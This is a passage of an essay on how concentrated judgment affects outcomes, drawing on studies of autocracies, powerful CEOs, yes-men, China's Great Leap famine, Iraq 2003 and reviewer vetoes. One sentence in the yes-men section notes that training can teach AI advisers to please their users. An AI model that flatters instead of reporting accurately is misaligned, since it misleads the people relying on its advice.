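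In 1991 Sah pointed to a pattern, though he had no statistical test of it. Most developing countries had been highly centralised over the previous four decades, usually as dictatorships, and most of them had done badly. This was his reply to defenders of strong rule, who cited South Korea and Singapore as proof that it speeds up development. The Soviet economy had some remarkably good periods within a disappointing record, which is also what one would expect from his argument.

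Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, tested the conjecture and found that growth varied more under autocracy than under democracy, both between countries and within them over time. Autocracies were also more likely to be among both the best and the worst performers. *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, a Bet On It blog post on the study, reports that the variance was 4.5 times as large in dictatorships, which makes the typical swing (the standard deviation) about twice as large. It also warns that the growth figures for the Communist countries look false in hindsight.

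Later work found the same pattern in other data. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, which covers more than 180 states and goes back to 1789, found that growth varied more among autocracies than among democracies over both short and long periods. *Democracy, Diversification, and Growth Reversals* (Cuberes and Jerzmanowski, 2008) found that reversals, in which a country's trend growth turns sharply up or down, were more frequent and more severe in non-democracies.

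The greater volatility of autocracies is therefore fairly well established, but its cause is not. Autocracies are often poorer, and a poor country that sells mostly oil or copper will have booms and slumps whoever governs it. War and unreliable statistics also make growth look erratic. Sah's mechanism could account for much of the difference or very little of it.

### Leaders who died in office

Comparing growth under successive leaders does not solve the problem, because growth affects who governs. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* points out that coups are less likely when the economy is growing, and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession. A slump may therefore bring in a new leader who did not cause it.

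Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, examined whether economic growth changed after national leaders died in office from illness or accident. Using deaths since the Second World War, they found that growth shifted in both directions, with the strongest effects in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints. This is the best evidence that the individual leader matters, because the timing of these deaths is close to random and not a result of the economy.

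But such deaths are rare, and the result turned out to be fragile. *Shrinking dictators* (Easterly and Pennings, 2017) notes that the sample contained only 22 democratic leaders, too few to rule out an effect in democracies. It also reports that when other researchers repeated the analysis with a newer edition of the same growth database, they found the reverse, that leaders in democracies affected growth and autocrats did not.

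### Telling leaders from luck

In *Leader Value Added* (2020), William Easterly and Steven Pennings then asked whether anyone could identify the good and bad leaders. They borrowed a method that researchers use to rate schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. They took the average growth rate under each leader and subtracted the region's growth at the time and part of the country's growth under other leaders. They then shrank the remainder towards zero, by more if the leader served briefly or the country's growth was erratic.

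Easterly and Pennings studied roughly 650 leaders who served at least three years and found an effect on growth that they could distinguish from zero for only about 45. For the other 93%, they could not tell whether the leader had helped, harmed or done nothing. In simulations, judging leaders by their raw growth records gave a typical error of 3.2 percentage points, while assuming that all leaders were equally good gave an error of only 1.5. The best available method gave an error of about 1.3.

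Easterly and Pennings estimate that leaders' effects on annual growth have a standard deviation of 1.35 percentage points in autocracies and 1.04 in established democracies, but the difference is not statistically significant. Annual growth is also much noisier in autocracies, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points against 2.6, so even if autocrats matter more, it is harder to tell which of them do. The published version, *Leader value added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2025), again concludes that leaders of non-democracies are not much more likely to stand out.

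These figures can be used to estimate roughly how much of autocracies' extra volatility comes from their leaders. The squared effects of leader, country and luck add up to a variance in annual growth of about 27 for autocracies and 8 for democracies. The greater variation among autocratic leaders accounts for about 0.7 of the difference of 19, or 4%. In ten-year averages, where good and bad luck partly cancel, the leaders' share rises to about a quarter.

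That estimate could be too low or too high. The method gives each leader one fixed effect for the whole term, so a ruler who makes an excellent decision one year and a ruinous one the next looks average, and the swings are attributed to chance. This lowers the estimate by leaving out the kind of error that Sah had in mind. The method also attributes to the leader the lasting contributions of finance ministers, central bankers and everyone else in government, which raises the estimate. The data cannot show which bias is larger.

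### Singapore and South Korea

Under this method, leaders still get some of the credit for the famous successes. Singapore's income per person grew by about 6.3% a year over the 30 years of Lee Kuan Yew's rule that the data cover, enough to multiply it about six and a half times. Easterly and Pennings credit Lee himself with 2.1 points a year. South Korea's grew by 6.4% a year for 19 years under Park Chung Hee, and they credit Park with 1.8 points. Both estimates are clearly different from zero. Sah named Idi Amin as the counterpart to Lee and Park at the other extreme. Uganda's income per person fell by about a fifth during Amin's eight years, and Easterly and Pennings estimate his own contribution at −2.7 points a year.

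Strong rulers can therefore do a great deal of good, but the examples of Lee and Park support only limited conclusions. Even their estimated contributions are only about a third of the growth that admirers attribute to them. Leaders of established democracies also appear near the top of the list, including Hayato Ikeda, Japan's prime minister in the early 1960s, with 2.8 points. Deng Xiaoping, who opened up China's economy, does not stand out statistically, partly because China's growth was noisy and partly because it was also fast under other leaders. Easterly and Pennings concede that their method gives too little credit to leaders like Deng, who may have changed a country permanently.

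It is also unclear whether Singapore is an example of one-person rule. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, class it among the autocracies that govern through institutions, in this case the People's Action Party. They observe that famous cases of growth without democracy, from Britain's industrial revolution to modern China, had some institution that shared power, such as a ruling party, an organised military or a legislature that could check the monarch. Lee may have dominated his party's decisions anyway, but a country with a dominant leader and a working party differs from one where the leader has left every other body without influence.

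### Personalist rule

The difference matters because Sah's argument is about the number of deciders, which varies widely among autocracies. Under personalist rule, one leader controls policy and appointments, rather than a party, army or legislature. Blattman and colleagues compared personalist governments with other autocracies and with democracies in 176 countries from 1961 to 2010.

Growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in autocracies with working institutions and 1.37% in personalist autocracies. An extra percentage point of growth a year makes a country's income 64% higher after fifty years than it would otherwise be. Growth was much more volatile in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies.

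These are simple averages, and personalist rulers may take over countries that were already in trouble. Blattman and colleagues therefore estimated how a country's income changed after its type of government changed, controlling for its fixed characteristics, worldwide shocks and its income in the previous four years. With their preferred measure, a move from democracy to personalist autocracy reduced income by close to 1% in the first year. A move to an autocracy with working institutions had no reliable effect. Personalist governments also had less private investment, and with some of the measures they were associated with poorer schooling and higher child mortality.

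This penalty depends on how one decides which governments are personalist. Blattman and colleagues tried six measures, and only two showed a statistically clear penalty. One tracks how far a ruler controls offices and is free from party and military constraints, and the other counts the branches of government that can block a change of policy. A third measure showed a penalty that was not statistically clear, and the remaining three showed roughly none. The measures agree poorly with one another, and researchers even disagree about whether Mao's China counts as personalist. All six also treat a small ruling elite much like a single ruler. The estimates are causal only if the four earlier years of income account for everything that both affected the economy and brought the ruler to power.

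If the penalty is real, the invented example is too favorable to single rulers, because it gives them the same average growth as everyone else. The results also complicate Sah's explanation. If the number of deciders were the main source of volatility, growth should vary most in personalist countries, but Blattman and colleagues describe high variance as common to both kinds of autocracy and single out the personalist ones for their low average.

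### Powerful chief executives

Companies provide a cleaner test in some ways, because there are many of them, they work under the same laws, and investors price them every day. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, applied Sah's reasoning to 336 large American firms from 1992 to 1999. They argued that a firm will make fewer extreme decisions, good or bad, if its chief executive has to compromise with colleagues.

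One study measured chief executives' power by three signs: having founded the firm, being the only manager on the board, and holding the top titles without sharing them. It then calculated each firm's average monthly share return, excluding what movements in the whole market explained. The standard deviation of this return was 1.4% among the fifth of firms with the most powerful chief executives and 0.7% among the fifth with the least powerful. The powerful group contained both the best and the worst performers. By Sah's arithmetic, replacing four independent deciders with one also doubles the standard deviation.

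The link held after adjusting for a firm's size, age, debt, industry and other factors. Having a founder in charge raised the typical monthly deviation by about 1.2 points, nearly a fifth of its average size. Being the only manager on the board also mattered, but concentrating titles in one person had no clear effect.

A chief executive's power had no consistent effect on average performance. Firms run by their founders earned about 1.7 percentage points more on their assets. Firms whose chief executive was the only manager on the board earned about 1.2 points less, although investors valued them slightly more highly. Giving the chief executive several top titles made no clear difference.

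Adams and colleagues consider whether the causation might run the other way, with unpredictable businesses giving their chief executives more power. They note that an older theory predicts such businesses would give them less, because owners have more reason to constrain managers when the business is uncertain. After further tests, they conclude that the data are consistent with power causing volatility. That is a reasonable reading, but the chief executives were not assigned to firms at random. A founder may still be in charge because the firm is young and experimental, and adjusting for age and industry accounts for this only roughly.

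Another difficulty is that all 336 firms were in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, in 1998, so a founder who had ruined a firm by 1996 would not appear. Adams and colleagues point out that leaving out such failures would hide some of the volatility, so the true difference may be larger. It would also make the average result under powerful chief executives look better than it was.

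### When powerful people play safe

*CEO Power and Dispersion of Acquirer Returns* (Gong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in takeovers, where more powerful chief executives had a narrower range of results. The study covered 3,180 takeovers that American companies announced between 1996 and 2023. It measured how far the buyer's share price moved, beyond what the market explained, in the five days around each announcement. An increase of one standard deviation in power went with gains about 5.7% smaller when investors liked a deal and losses about 5.1% smaller when they did not. The effect was about twice as large during the financial crisis.

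They argue that a chief executive can lose their reputation or job over a failed takeover, which is highly visible, while the personal reward for a successful one is smaller. One who is free to choose will therefore turn down such gambles. They also draw on Sah's work with Joseph Stiglitz, in which projects that need several successive approvals are screened more strictly. On this view, power widens the range of results in everyday decisions and narrows it in prominent ones.

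This is plausible, but the study's measure of power makes the result hard to interpret. A chief executive scores a point for each of five features: chairing the board, serving for a long time, having few independent directors, enjoying strong protection against removal, and having a large board. Gong and colleagues count large boards because they can be weak, but large boards also contain more people who might object, so some of the caution in the data could come from dispersed judgment. Protection against removal should also make a chief executive less afraid of being dismissed, so the fear of losing a reputation would have to explain much of the effect. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, could not be voted out, so he had less reason than most chief executives to be cautious about buying Instagram.

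The two results also differ in size. Adams and colleagues found a twofold difference in spread between the extremes of power, while Gong and colleagues found a change of about 5% for each standard deviation. The evidence that powerful chief executives make a firm's overall performance more volatile is stronger than the evidence that they make it steadier. But Sah's conjecture cannot hold for every decision, because a single decider may use the power to avoid risk.

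Other researchers doubt that chief executives matter much. According to Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, Arturo Bris and Maryam Zargari studied 3,692 chief executives in 2,103 firms around the world and found that the executives explained only about 2% of the variation in share returns. Worldwide economic changes explained 11%, national changes 4% and industry changes 1%.

Two per cent is a larger effect than it sounds, because it is a share of variance. If yearly returns in a group of firms have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, chief executives who account for 2% of the variance would have effects with a standard deviation of about 5.7 points a year, which is very large for any one firm. Share returns may also miss part of a leader's contribution, because the share price already reflects the success investors expect from a good chief executive. And an average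 over all firms includes many whose chief executives have little freedom. The 2% figure is a good reason not to credit a company's fortunes to its chief executive, but it does not conflict with the finding that results vary more where chief executives have more power.

### When volatility does harm

More volatile results are not necessarily worse. In the invented example, the single ruler's average result was as good as that of the 16 deciders. Whether the extra spread does harm depends on how gains and losses add up, who bears them, and whether anyone can remove a bad decider.

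Losses hurt more than equal gains help when each additional success is worth less than the one before. Sah shows this with managers who appoint their own successors. If one manager makes all the appointments, a good one fills the firm with good people and a bad one with bad people, so quality varies widely. Suppose a firm earns 10 with two good managers, 7 with one and nothing with none. A firm that always has one good manager earns 7. A firm that has two half the time and none the other half has the same number of good managers over time but earns 5 on average.

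Compounding can raise the average result of gambling on one ruler. If a ruler stays for twenty years and produces steady growth of either 6% or −2%, with equal chances, the country's income more than triples in the lucky case and falls by a third in the unlucky one. The average of the two outcomes is nearly double the starting income, whereas steady growth of 2%, the average of the two rates, would raise it by only about half. Someone comparing total income across a hundred such countries would choose the gamble, but someone who had to live in one of them might not, because people in the unlucky countries get no share of the others' gains.

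Like the person with a hundred countries, an investor with shares in hundreds of firms, such as a pension fund, can tolerate volatile founders because the few great successes pay for the failures. The employees of a single firm cannot spread their risk this way, and neither can the citizens of a single state.

How soon each ruler is replaced changes the calculation most. Suppose the ruler who produces 6% growth stays for twenty years, while people remove the one who produces −2% after five. Over the long run, the country spends four fifths of its time under good rulers and grows by 4.4% a year on average. Volatility is then an advantage, because good rulers stay longer than bad ones. If instead the bad rulers stay for twenty years and the good ones for five, average growth is −0.4%.

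Real countries are only slightly more likely to remove leaders when growth is poor. Easterly and Pennings found that growth one percentage point lower raised a leader's chance of leaving office in a given year by about half a percentage point, and part of that may reflect turmoil around the change itself. The typical chance is about one in six. At that rate, the ruler with −2% growth would have about a 19% chance of removal each year, against 15% for the ruler with 6%, and the country's long-run average growth would rise only from 2% to about 2.5%. Removing leaders faster for poor growth would not solve the problem by itself. In Easterly and Pennings' simulations, a leader whose average growth was one point higher than another's was truly better by only about 0.18 points, so a country that judged by growth alone would often dismiss unlucky leaders and keep incompetent ones.

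## Filtered information: what a single leader is told

Sah's argument concerns rulers who misjudge the facts. A ruler who controls everyone's career also tends to receive less accurate information, because the people who supply it could harm their careers by telling the truth. Concentrated judgment would then make results worse on average as well as more variable, which may be one reason Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu found slower growth under personalist rulers.

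### How bad news gets lost

Suppose the head of a steel company, who alone decides promotions, has announced that a new type of furnace will double output. An engineer notices cracks in the first one. She may blame him or doubt his commitment if he reports them, and the furnace may last until he has moved to another job, so he writes that work is on schedule apart from minor repairs. His manager, who also wants a promotion, leaves out the repairs. The head of the company reads that work is on schedule and orders ten more furnaces. Anyone who reports the cracks now must also explain why nobody mentioned them before.

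Slight caution at each layer of management can keep much of the bad news from a leader. If four layers each pass on a piece of bad news 80% of the time, it reaches the top only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Suppose also that one project in four is failing and that news of success always gets through. When the leader hears that a project is going well, there is still a 16% chance that it is failing. If no bad news gets through, that chance is 25%, the same as before she read the report, so she learns nothing from good news.

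Subordinates may hide bad news from any boss, but concentrating judgment in one leader makes this worse by removing the other people they could tell. An engineer who expects an auditor, a rival manager or a newspaper to find a defect has a reason to report it first, but is safer keeping quiet when one person decides every promotion and punishment.

### Yes men and frightened subjects

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued that workers can have reason to filter what they tell a boss even if the boss is neither vain nor cruel. A firm wants its workers to put effort into finding things out, but often it can judge their findings only by a supervisor's opinion. Workers then do better by guessing what the supervisor thinks than by reporting what they found.

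Suppose a boss has a hunch about whether demand will rise, and her hunches are right 60% of the time. A worker who studies the market is right 80% of the time and earns a bonus if his report matches her hunch. If he doesn't know the hunch, he does best by reporting honestly, because an honest report matches it 56% of the time and a false one 44%. If he does know it, he earns the most by repeating it, and the advice she gets is then right only 60% of the time. She also loses the reports she most needs, the ones that contradict her hunch, where the study is right 73% of the time. A boss who keeps her opinion to herself would get better advice, but a leader whose opinions are well known can't do that. AI advisers don't compete for promotion, but training can also teach them to please, as a later section discusses.

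Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that workers' wish to conform is likely to make decisions more centralised. A boss who hears only her own view repeated gains little from consulting anyone. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that under a well-designed contract a worker will make the effort and report truthfully. A company may manage this because courts can enforce the contract, but an all-powerful ruler has more trouble, because nobody can hold the ruler to a promise not to punish bad news.

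In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described a problem that arises when the penalty is prison instead of a lost bonus, which he called the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less their declarations of support reveal about their loyalty, so the ruler can't tell loyal followers from plotters pretending to be loyal. More repression may deter plotters, but it makes those declarations even less informative. Wintrobe thought rulers respond partly by overpaying the people they depend on.

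### Why a ruler might want a worse adviser

Egorov and Sonin (2023), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, argue that clever advisers are the most dangerous. In their model, a ruler facing a challenger is either vulnerable or safe, and only the adviser has evidence about which. Every adviser notices real danger, but a less competent one also sees danger where there is none. If the adviser gives a warning, the ruler takes burdensome precautions and survives.

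An adviser who sees danger can also say that all is well. If the danger is real, the ruler falls and the adviser collects a reward R from the new ruler. If it isn't, the ruler survives and inflicts a punishment π. An honest adviser earns a wage w. Writing p for the chance that a danger the adviser sees is real, betrayal brings pR − (1 − p)π on average, so the adviser betrays the ruler when

R > (w + (1 − p)π) / p.

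Suppose the ruler is vulnerable a fifth of the time, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 5.

| How often the adviser recognises that the ruler is safe | Chance that a danger the adviser sees is real | False alarms, as a share of all cases | Reward needed to buy a betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | None | 1 |
| 90% | 71% | 8% | 3.4 |
| Half the time | 33% | 40% | 13 |
| Never | 20% | 80% | 25 |

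Egorov and Sonin argue that competent advisers are easier for a rival to bribe, because they can tell when the ruler is about to fall. Mediocre advisers are too unsure to risk betrayal and stay loyal, but the ruler who relies on them takes many needless precautions. Rulers who have repressed their opponents can expect harsher treatment if they lose power, so they value loyalty more, choose less competent advisers and make worse decisions. Egorov and Sonin therefore expect able people around a new ruler and loyal mediocrities around an ageing one.

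A co-author of an earlier version of Egorov and Sonin's model called it a "toy model" in The Moscow Times (*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, 2013), good for a rough idea of how things work but not for precise forecasts. Egorov and Sonin also mention an exception, Francisco Franco, who brought competent reformers into Spain's government two decades into his rule. Their weak adviser raises too many alarms, while the steel engineer raises too few. Fear can therefore leave a ruler either paranoid or complacent, and it is unclear from the theory alone which will happen.

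### The Great Leap Forward

Shortly before June 1957, Mao Zedong invited open criticism of the Chinese Communist Party, then turned on the critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) recounts that the party branded nearly half a million people as rightists, took away their jobs and sent many to labour camps. In 83 counties with suitable records, government officials made up 60% of the victims on average. Criticism of the state's grain collection was one of the main grounds for being branded a rightist.

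In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise farm and factory output rapidly. Local officials competed to announce impossible harvests, and the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, celebrated their claims. Reported national grain output exceeded the true figure by 88% in 1958 and by 59% in 1959.

The state took 80% to 90% of whatever surplus a district appeared to have, so inflated reports left the district with less grain. Suppose a county grows 100 units of grain and needs 80. If the state takes 85% of the true surplus, the county keeps 83. If its officials report a harvest of 150, the apparent surplus is 70, the state takes about 60, and the county keeps about 40, half of what it needs. Nationally, grain output fell by 13% between 1957 and 1959 while the amount the state took rose by 40%. Officials who could not fill their quotas accused farmers of hiding grain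 and searched their homes.

In July 1959 party leaders met at Lushan. According to Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, was the only high-level leader known to have warned of a possible famine. Peng criticised the Leap in a private letter to Mao. Mao circulated the letter, denounced Peng as the head of an anti-party group, replaced him as defence minister and began a new campaign against "right opportunists".

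The warning came about four months before the state collected that autumn's grain. Deaths peaked early in 1960, and the government began a systematic response only that summer. Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

Some of the filtering came from Mao himself. By July 1959 a senior colleague, Peng Dehuai, had told him that something was badly wrong. Mao and his followers were unwilling to believe reports of poor harvests, and many leaders argued that any shortfall must come from lax enforcement of collective farming. Mao had also cut the meetings of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's innermost body, from twice a week to six times a year. Anyone who saw what happened to Peng had a strong reason not to repeat his warning.

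### Ambition, fear or slow information

Economists and political scientists disagree about how much of the famine to blame on frightened or ambitious officials. Meng and colleagues find that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural China still had about 2,329 calories per person per day, nearly three times the 804 they estimate people needed to stay alive. The countryside as a whole therefore had enough food to prevent mass starvation, but some places had far too little. Across 19 provinces, death rates during the famine were higher where the land was more productive, the reverse of what one would expect.

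Meng and colleagues estimated output from weather, land and population instead of relying on inflated harvest figures. They found the same pattern when they used the 1990 census to count survivors born in each county around the famine years.

Meng and colleagues' explanation is that the state set each region's quota in advance, using harvests that were often two or more years old, and tried to take everything above local needs. Suppose two regions each need 100 units of grain. The fertile one usually grows 200 and owes 100. The poorer one usually grows 120 and owes 20. If both harvests fall by 15%, the fertile region grows 170 and keeps 70, while the poorer one grows 102 and keeps 82. They calculate that this mechanism explains 32% to 43% of the deaths. It can operate even if nobody lies, as long as the government learns about a bad harvest too late. Measures of provincial leaders' political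 zeal, including the size of the 1957 purge, explained little of the difference between provinces.

Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, blamed provincial leaders' ambition for excessive grain collection during China's Great Leap famine. They compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who lacked the privileges of full members and so had more to gain from pleasing Beijing. Excessive grain collection was about 3% higher under alternate members, and a leader's rank alone explained almost 17% of the excess death rate.

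That result now deserves little weight. The editors of the American Political Science Review warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that errors may make the core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, and found a gap in grain collection three times as large as the overall gap. This design is better because leaders close to the line should otherwise be similar, but the claim still needs confirmation from researchers with independent data.

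He and Wu blame fear, drawing on much finer data, purge records from about 1,400 counties. Counties that had punished more people in 1957 were more likely to boast of record yields in the *People's Daily* and to take too much grain, and they tended to suffer more deaths. He and Wu found no such link for two earlier campaigns of repression, which had nothing to do with grain policy.

He and Wu also compared counties on either side of the military front in the civil war of 1946 to 1949. The counties that came under Communist control later had nearly twice as many purge victims, and their death rates in 1960 were about a fifth higher. The shifting front makes this close to a natural experiment, although later control could have worsened the famine in other ways, for instance by leaving a county with less experienced administrators.

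The effect on deaths in the main comparison is modest. Moving a county from 55 purge victims to 226 raises its predicted death rate in a famine year from 26 to 28 per thousand people, compared with 10 to 13 in ordinary years. But this captures only the difference between more and less frightened counties, not the fear that officials across China shared because they all knew about the purge.

Fear and slow information probably worked together. Meng and colleagues' explanation accounts for less than half of the deaths, and some of the delay they describe came from politics, because the purge had sent able statisticians away for re-education and Mao's circle distrusted the reports it received. Fixed quotas also gave the central government some protection from local leaders, who both overstated and understated harvests. The explanations differ most on what would have helped. Better roads and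 telephones could have corrected an honest but slow system, but if officials were sending false figures out of fear, those figures would only have reached Beijing sooner.

### Iraq in 2003

The United States and Iraq both held false beliefs when they went to war in 2003, even though the United States had free speech and many agencies. This is some evidence that frightened subordinates do not cause most disasters of this kind.

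The Iraqi Perspectives Project, an American military research team, studied captured documents and interviewed senior Iraqi officials for a 2006 report. It found that Saddam Hussein had wrongly expected France and Russia to prevent a war, and the Americans to stop short of Baghdad if one came. Commanders exaggerated the readiness of their units, and officials reported progress on weapons projects that existed only on paper. Those interviewed had a motive to blame everything on Saddam, but some of the false reports survive in writing.

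American intelligence agencies were wrong about Iraq's weapons. In October 2002 they jointly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

Dispersed judgment did produce disagreement. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that the nuclear programme had restarted, and Energy Department experts doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were meant for enriching uranium. The joint estimate included both objections. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, found no stockpiles and asked for more time. None of these doubters could stop the invasion. Congress could have refused to authorise it, but the House voted in favour by 296 to 133 and the Senate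 by 77 to 23.

The agencies were also less independent than their number suggests. Much of the evidence for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying. His claims reached the Americans through German intelligence. When ten agencies rely on the same informant, their agreement on that question is worth little more than the judgment of one agency.

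The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that most of the main judgments in the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons went beyond the underlying evidence, and blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had the weapons. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found in 2005 that no analyst had changed a judgment under political pressure, though it described a climate that did not encourage scepticism. Unlike Saddam's subordinates, American analysts did not face his punishments, but they mostly shared an assumption and a set of sources, so their errors were correlated.

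The inquiries led to rules that require American analysts to describe how good their sources are, state how confident they are and consider other explanations. These rules may have prevented later mistakes, but they could not undo the war. Saddam's government never held a similar inquiry, and it fell within weeks of the invasion. Egorov and Sonin point out that the Iraq war did not threaten stability in the United States the way Saddam's own wars threatened his regime. This was partly because the United States was far stronger than its opponent. A weaker democracy might not have survived long enough to learn from such a mistake.

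### Officials around Xi Jinping

The evidence on China's present leadership comes mostly from interviews. The Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping Has Made His Government Afraid to Govern* republishes a Wall Street Journal report from late November 2026 in which government advisers and former officials describe officials who withhold bad news from Xi and sometimes make up good news.

The report's central case is Yi Huiman, who ran China's securities regulator. When Chinese shares hit a five-year low in early 2024, Yi told Xi that a weak economy was the cause and that he could do little about it. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Obawy chińskich urzędników. Nie przekazują Xi złych informacji*, the authorities dismissed Yi that February and opened a corruption investigation in 2025. They prosecuted him for bribery in September 2026.

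According to IANS's *Xi's purges hurt governance, diplomacy*, the Journal did not establish that Yi's assessment was the formal basis for the prosecution. A regulator who presides over a five-year low could lose the job in many countries. But if other officials believe that the warning ended Yi's career, they have reason to keep quiet, whatever the actual cause.

Xi reportedly thought that China's shares should outperform India's because China's economy is bigger, and saw the gap as a failure of narrative. In 2026 China's main share index fell about 20% from its June peak. The authorities froze new share offerings, restricted bets on falling prices and ordered state funds to buy, according to Infobae's *Las purgas de Xi Jinping paralizan la toma de decisiones* (2026). Economists told the Journal that these measures do not address the deeper problems. Fixing those problems would mean admitting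 the weakness that Yi had described.

The report also describes a summit in September 2026, after which Beijing announced that the two countries had agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication. The White House had made no such commitment. American officials suspected that Xi's subordinates had invented the agreement to please him. That is a guess by the other side in a negotiation, and a misunderstanding or a bargaining tactic could also explain the announcement.

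Fear led Mao's officials to do too much, but it seems to make Xi's officials do too little. Mao's officials had a clear target, more grain, and could show loyalty by exceeding it. Officials facing a weak economy under Xi have a much less clear idea of what he would want, so waiting for instructions is safer. The same caution affects appointments, since few officials will recommend a candidate who might later fall from favour. Only 162 of the Central Committee's 205 full members attended its annual meeting in October 2026.

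Beijing publicly attributes the purges to corruption. Rzeczpospolita cites official figures showing that the party's discipline bodies acted against more than 983,000 people in 2025. The corruption is real, and it can distort information too. The party has long used confidential reports by journalists to learn what the censored press can't print. The Associated Press article *In Xi's China, even internal reports fall prey to censorship* recounts how officials in Shanxi province gave reporters cash and gold to hide a mine accident that killed 38 people.

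Those confidential reports are an institutional response to the dictator's dilemma, and they have sometimes worked. In late 2019 a reporter for the state news agency assured the public that the new coronavirus did not spread between people, while privately warning senior officials of a mysterious and dangerous disease. But a dozen Chinese academics, businesspeople and state journalists told the Associated Press that frank reports have become riskier as Xi's power has grown. It is unclear how much this has changed Xi's decisions.

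### An elected president and his Cabinet

Elected leaders also choose and dismiss the people who advise them. The Daily Beast's *Cabinet Leak Exposes Alarming White House Trend* cites a Politico article in which a senior official said that trying to anticipate Donald Trump's wishes "turns most of the Cabinet into yes people", and that members with no earlier relationship with Trump are unable to tell him the truth. Trump reportedly tests his aides' honesty by asking questions he already knows the answer to, but this can catch lies only on subjects where he doesn't need their advice.

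A White House spokesman, Davis Ingle, denied that Trump's appointees treat him like a monarch. The critics are anonymous and may have their own grievances. But they could take those grievances to a newspaper, and people outside the Cabinet can still contradict the president. The same article mentions a federal judge who ordered Trump to remove his name from the Kennedy Center.

A column in the Los Angeles Times argues that Trump would have planned the 2026 war with Iran better if he had taken the plan to Congress, because opponents would have asked what he would do if Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz and he would have had to prepare an answer. That is plausible, but Congress debated Iraq in 2002 and approved a war on evidence that one of its committees later rejected. A legislature can correct a president's mistake only if enough of its members examine the evidence for themselves and are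 willing to vote no.

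## Missing vetoes: boards and colleagues who cannot say no

Peng Dehuai warned Mao about famine in 1959, but he had no veto, so Mao was free to ignore him. A veto lets someone stop a decision that the leader still wants.

Some people hold a veto that they don't dare to use. Facebook's directors could formally have rejected the purchase of Instagram in 2012, but Mark Zuckerberg had enough votes to replace them. An auditor who needs the chief executive's support to be reappointed is in a similar position. A list of who must sign a decision is therefore of little use unless the reader also knows what happened to the last person who refused. Officials and soldiers can also block a decision by declining to carry it out, which a later section discusses.

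### One reviewer or two

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz worked out when a second reviewer is worth having. They compared two ways of using two fallible reviewers who judge independently and tell each other only yes or no. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both approve, so each has a veto. In a polyarchy, either can launch a project alone, even one the other has rejected.

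If each reviewer approves a certain kind of project with probability p, a hierarchy approves it with probability p². A polyarchy approves it with probability p + (1 − p)p, because the second reviewer may approve what the first rejected.

Suppose that half of all projects are good, and that a reviewer approves 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. A good project earns 1. If a bad project loses 1, a single reviewer's approvals earn an average of 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25 per project considered. The same calculation gives the other values in this table.

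| Who must approve | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Value per project if a bad one loses 1 | Value per project if a bad one loses 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| Either of two (polyarchy) | 96% | 51% | 0.225 | −0.795 |
| Both of two (hierarchy) | 64% | 9% | 0.275 | 0.095 |
| Any two of three | 90% | 22% | 0.34 | −0.09 |
| All three | 51% | 3% | 0.24 | 0.19 |
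| Any four of five | 74% | 3% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

When gains and losses are equal, a second veto improves the result only slightly. When a bad project loses five times what a good one earns, a single reviewer does worse than rejecting every project, while two reviewers who can each veto a project still make a profit.

Out of every 100 good projects, the second veto blocks 16 that a single reviewer would have accepted, and out of every 100 bad ones, it blocks 21. It raises profit only if a bad project loses more than 16/21, or about 76%, of what a good one earns. Below that level, a second chance to accept a project is worth more than a second veto. If a good project earns 1 and a bad one loses 0.1, the polyarchy makes 0.45 per project, one reviewer 0.39 and the hierarchy 0.32. An investment fund that puts small sums into start-ups might therefore let any partner back a company alone.

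Sah suspected that strict hierarchies hold back innovation, because people tend to reject good ideas that are unfamiliar. Almost every large office equipment company except Xerox failed to see a market for photocopying. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's famous paper on pricing options before one of them accepted it. Companies add to the problem when their technical, marketing and financial departments each have a veto. With the reviewers in the example, three vetoes would stop nearly half of all good projects.

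Competition between organisations can recover some of these losses. If two rival firms each require two approvals, and an inventor rejected by one can go to the other, 87% of good projects and 17% of bad ones are accepted. Both figures are better than a single reviewer's.

Sah and Stiglitz doubt that keeping all the authority while promising not to interfere is the same as dispersing it. People expect a leader who has the right to intervene to use it when something seems wrong, which requires gathering information. Only a firm commitment not to intervene would make the two arrangements equivalent.

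### How strict a committee should be

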